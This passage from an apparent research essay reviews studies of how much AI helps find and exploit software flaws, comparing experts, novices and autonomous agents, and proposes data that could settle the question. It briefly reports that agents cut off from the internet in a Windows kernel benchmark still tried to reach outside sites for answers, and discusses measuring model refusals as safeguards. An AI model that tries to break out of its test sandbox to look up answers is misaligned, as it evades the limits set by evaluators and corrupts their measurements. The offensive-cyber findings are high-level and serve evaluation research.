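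The flaws also have to be absent from the models' training data, which may include published ones. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) included flaws that its researchers had reported privately and that had no public fix or advisory at the time of the tests. Agents may also look for the answers online. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cut its agents off from the internet, but some still tried to reach outside sites such as Microsoft's security advisory page.

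### What controlled studies have measured

No published study appears to have run all four groups on fresh software. The largest randomised trial is RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned to measure how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Its 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI models from 2025, attempted three complete attacks on practice systems.

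On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the measured gains were small enough to be due to chance. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards.

The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, but RAND added one afterwards. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

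RAND's participants used chatbots from 2025, while Claude Code was a newer agent that could run commands itself. That difference could explain why, across the two RAND studies, people seem to have made the AI less effective. To find out what a person adds, RAND would have to give new participants Claude Code.

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, asked 24 novices and 24 experts to work out what two compiled programs did, one with a language model's help and one without. The model raised the novices' rate of understanding by about 98 percent, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and the model sometimes misled them about vulnerabilities. This counts against the prediction that gains rise with skill.

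*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, added the missing group by having nine models analyse the same two programs alone. Statistical tests ruled out GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 or Kimi K3 scoring more than one point below the best human analysts on a seven-point scale. All four groups have now worked on these programs, but the people had help from older models than those tested alone. The score also measures how well someone understands a small puzzle program, which is only part of finding an unknown flaw in a large one.

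Lin and colleagues came closest to real conditions by testing on a live network of about 8,000 computers. Over ten hours, the better version of their agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid flaws and outscored nine of the ten professionals. GPT-5 beat half of the professionals when it ran in the ARTEMIS scaffold but only two when it ran in OpenAI's Codex, so a trial with a poor scaffold would underestimate what AI can do alone.

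| Study | Experts alone | AI alone | Beginners with AI | Experts with AI | What it scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | Technical people, below expert level | Added later, with newer AI | Yes | Technical people, below expert level | Attacks on practice systems |
| Basque and colleagues | Yes | Added later, with newer AI | Yes | Yes | Understanding of two programs |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Valid flaws in a live network |
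| Tang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Three people | Competition puzzles |

Other studies are even less useful for telling the two accounts apart. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared only one novice using an AI agent with 29 earlier contestants. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that AI helped 58 people detect phishing and intrusions, but those tasks don't involve finding software flaws.

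Repair needs a separate trial. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for one, in which 60 freelance developers will repair known flaws with and without AI. Hidden tests will catch patches that pass the visible checks but leave the flaw open. In a pilot with eight students, repairs took an average of 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without, a difference too small to mean much with so few participants.

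Biologists have already run a trial with most of the groups. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices using AI with experts and with AI alone. On most tests, the best model working alone scored highest. On one, it scored 0.492, while novices with AI scored 0.253. But on a test of broad academic knowledge, novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. A security trial could easily give mixed results too.

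### Tests without volunteers

Researchers can also learn a lot from searches and attacks that are happening anyway, if the people who hold the data publish it.

| Measurement | Result that counts against the autonomy account | Result that counts against the multiplier account | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new models on the same code, at equal cost | New models find no more unless experts guide them | Each new model finds far more without expert guidance | AI companies, universities, security vendors |
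| Expert hours per confirmed flaw | Hours per flaw barely fall | Hours per flaw fall close to zero | Companies that search their own code |
| Share of searches that fail | Beginners and unattended agents almost always fail | Beginners succeed about as often as experts | AI companies, bug bounty platforms |
| Attacks that use unknown flaws | No increase long after capable models become public | A steep increase, including among unskilled groups | Google, VulnCheck, CISA, incident response firms |

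### Old and new models at equal cost

Because spending on searches rose along with the models' ability, a fair comparison has to hold spending fixed. Kim and colleagues came close by giving seven models a budget of 3 million output tokens for each of 12 components of the Windows kernel. The prompt named the component but didn't hint at where a flaw might be. A report counted only if its proof crashed a fresh copy of Windows.

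| Model | Distinct flaws | Total cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | $92 | $23 |

The models used the same number of tokens, but their costs differed. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 cost about the same, and GPT-6 Sol found 4.6 times as many flaws. DeepSeek's model cost the least per flaw, and about 20 runs of it would cost as much as GPT-6 Sol's search. More runs might not help much, though, because DeepSeek's model found only two more flaws in the last third of its budget, while GPT-6 Sol found 43.

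Kim and colleagues compared the dates of Microsoft's updates with the models' training or release dates and calculated that at most 11 percent of the findings could reflect published fixes a model had already seen. Across all their experiments, 146 distinct flaws still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later.

These results are evidence against the idea that an expert has to guide each search, at least for flaws that cause a crash. They don't show how many more flaws an expert would have found with GPT-6 Sol, because no people took part. The models also relied on tools that people had built. In a separate test, GPT-6 Sol found 67 percent fewer flaws without its disassembler, which turns a compiled program back into readable instructions.

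All seven models were fairly recent, so the test is weak evidence about progress between generations. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) ran three successive versions of Claude Opus in the same scaffold against a practice network. Opus 4.6 made 27 confirmed findings for $72, and Opus 4.8 made 31 for $112. The four extra findings cost about $10 each, versus an average of $2.68 for Opus 4.6. But the network was deliberately vulnerable, and the models may have been running out of flaws to find.

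Security vendors have even reported cases in which the older or cheaper model did better:

- In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost 5.7 times as much as Opus 4.6 at a medium setting and scored lower.
- *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost 35 times as much as the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and matched 11 fewer known flaws. In another scaffold the dearer model did better: Opus 5 matched 12 more flaws than Sonnet 5, at 4.2 times the cost.
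- Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that an earlier Claude model found 69 percent more flaws of one type than Mythos did. However, Semgrep used different methods to judge the two models, and it had set Mythos to look for many types of flaw at once.

These vendors sell code scanners and chose the tests themselves, which could bias the results towards making expensive models look unnecessary. Still, their results show that price is a poor guide to performance on limited tasks. Differences between models were far clearer on Kim and colleagues' much harder task.

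### Recording the tool and the human hours

A report that "AI found 100 flaws" could describe 20 hours of expert work or 2,000. CVE records could show which if they listed the model, the scaffold, the computing cost and the hours people spent. Lbath and colleagues note that published reports differ in how much a person contributed, and their autonomy scale could serve as a common format. The scale would still need to include hours, because it doesn't count any checking that people do after a run.

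Suppose experts once spent 40 hours on each confirmed flaw. If AI cuts that to 10 hours, each expert becomes four times as productive and remains essential, as the multiplier account holds. If AI cuts it to five minutes, the same staff could find 480 times as many flaws, and expert time would hardly limit the search.

Companies could easily leave setup work out of their records. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes more than 500 hours of testing and warns that the price of tokens is only part of the cost. Records should list setup hours separately because a team can reuse a scaffold on many projects.

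The value of that setup may also shrink as models improve. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) searched a production codebase whose flaws were not yet public. They compared a minimal prompt with a carefully written one plus a map of how the code's functions connect. The fuller version raised the severity-weighted number of findings by 86 percent for a small model, but by only 2 percent for GPT-5.5. If this holds more widely, some of the expertise that now goes into scaffolds will soon matter less.

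### Publishing the searches that fail

People rarely write about searches that find nothing. Suppose 1,000 beginners each search for six hours with AI. If five each find a real flaw, that is 1,200 hours of searching per flaw. If 300 do, it is 20 hours. News stories about the successful beginners could look the same in both cases.

Kim and colleagues published enough detail to show that 35 of their 84 searches found nothing. In real software, though, nobody knows how many flaws a search missed. Testers can count the misses if they plant the flaws themselves. According to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*, systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 37 percent of the planted flaws one year and 86 percent the next. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

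Bug bounty platforms could publish how many reports they reject, broken down by the sender's experience. VulnCheck, which runs a service for reporting vulnerabilities, has said that its flood of submissions in 2026 "started as slop" and later improved noticeably. A monthly acceptance rate would show how much they improved. AI companies could also count the vulnerability searches that never led to a report, although their users may object to having their work analysed.

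### Counting attacks that use unknown flaws

Project Glasswing's launch created a natural experiment because Anthropic gave some large firms access to Mythos Preview, while its rules barred Chinese and Russian firms. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the barred firms. The chance that attackers were already using a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 percent.

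Most of that 70 percent fall probably came from the extra disclosures, since Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws. If a firm discloses 2.5 times as many flaws and attackers use the same number as before, the share they use falls by 60 percent. For this test, researchers should count attacks rather than measure the share of disclosed flaws that attackers use.

Mosk also studied outside researchers, who did not have the model. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. In-house teams with AI seem to have displaced skilled outsiders, but those teams had experts too, so the result fits either account. A clearer test will be whether established researchers or newcomers report most of the serious flaws once outsiders have equally capable models.

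Counts of zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, are also slow to become complete. Victims may not notice an attack for months, so the figures for autumn 2026 will stay incomplete well into 2027. A low count could also mean only that attackers prefer flaws that already have patches. A rise that continued after adjusting for the larger number of searches and disclosures would be more informative, especially if investigators could link it to groups that previously had little skill.

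### Why one trial won't settle it

Results from one kind of software may not hold for another. Three components that read disk images accounted for 75 percent of the flaws in Kim and colleagues' model comparison. In those three, the models identified flaws in 33 of every 1,000 functions they inspected, compared with about 3 in the other nine components. A trial that used only disk-image code would make AI look far more productive than one that used network code. Results could also differ for flaws involving a program's intended rules, because people who know those rules can help the model more.

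Program size matters too. Doria and colleagues found that successful models tended to fetch large amounts of code and rarely looked back at it. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, between 2 and 39 percent, depending on the type of program, had reconstructed code too long for a model that can hold a million tokens. A model that matches an expert on a small puzzle may therefore need more help with a large application.

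The answer can also go out of date before the trial is published. RAND's participants finished in January 2026, and by April an agent could solve the challenges that nearly all of them had failed. Sperisen and colleagues now recommend tests with active defenders, because passive targets have become too easy. Researchers could easily rerun the AI-only group whenever a new model appears, but they would have to recruit new people to work with it. They would also need new targets, since flaws that maintainers have fixed and publicly described are no longer unknown.
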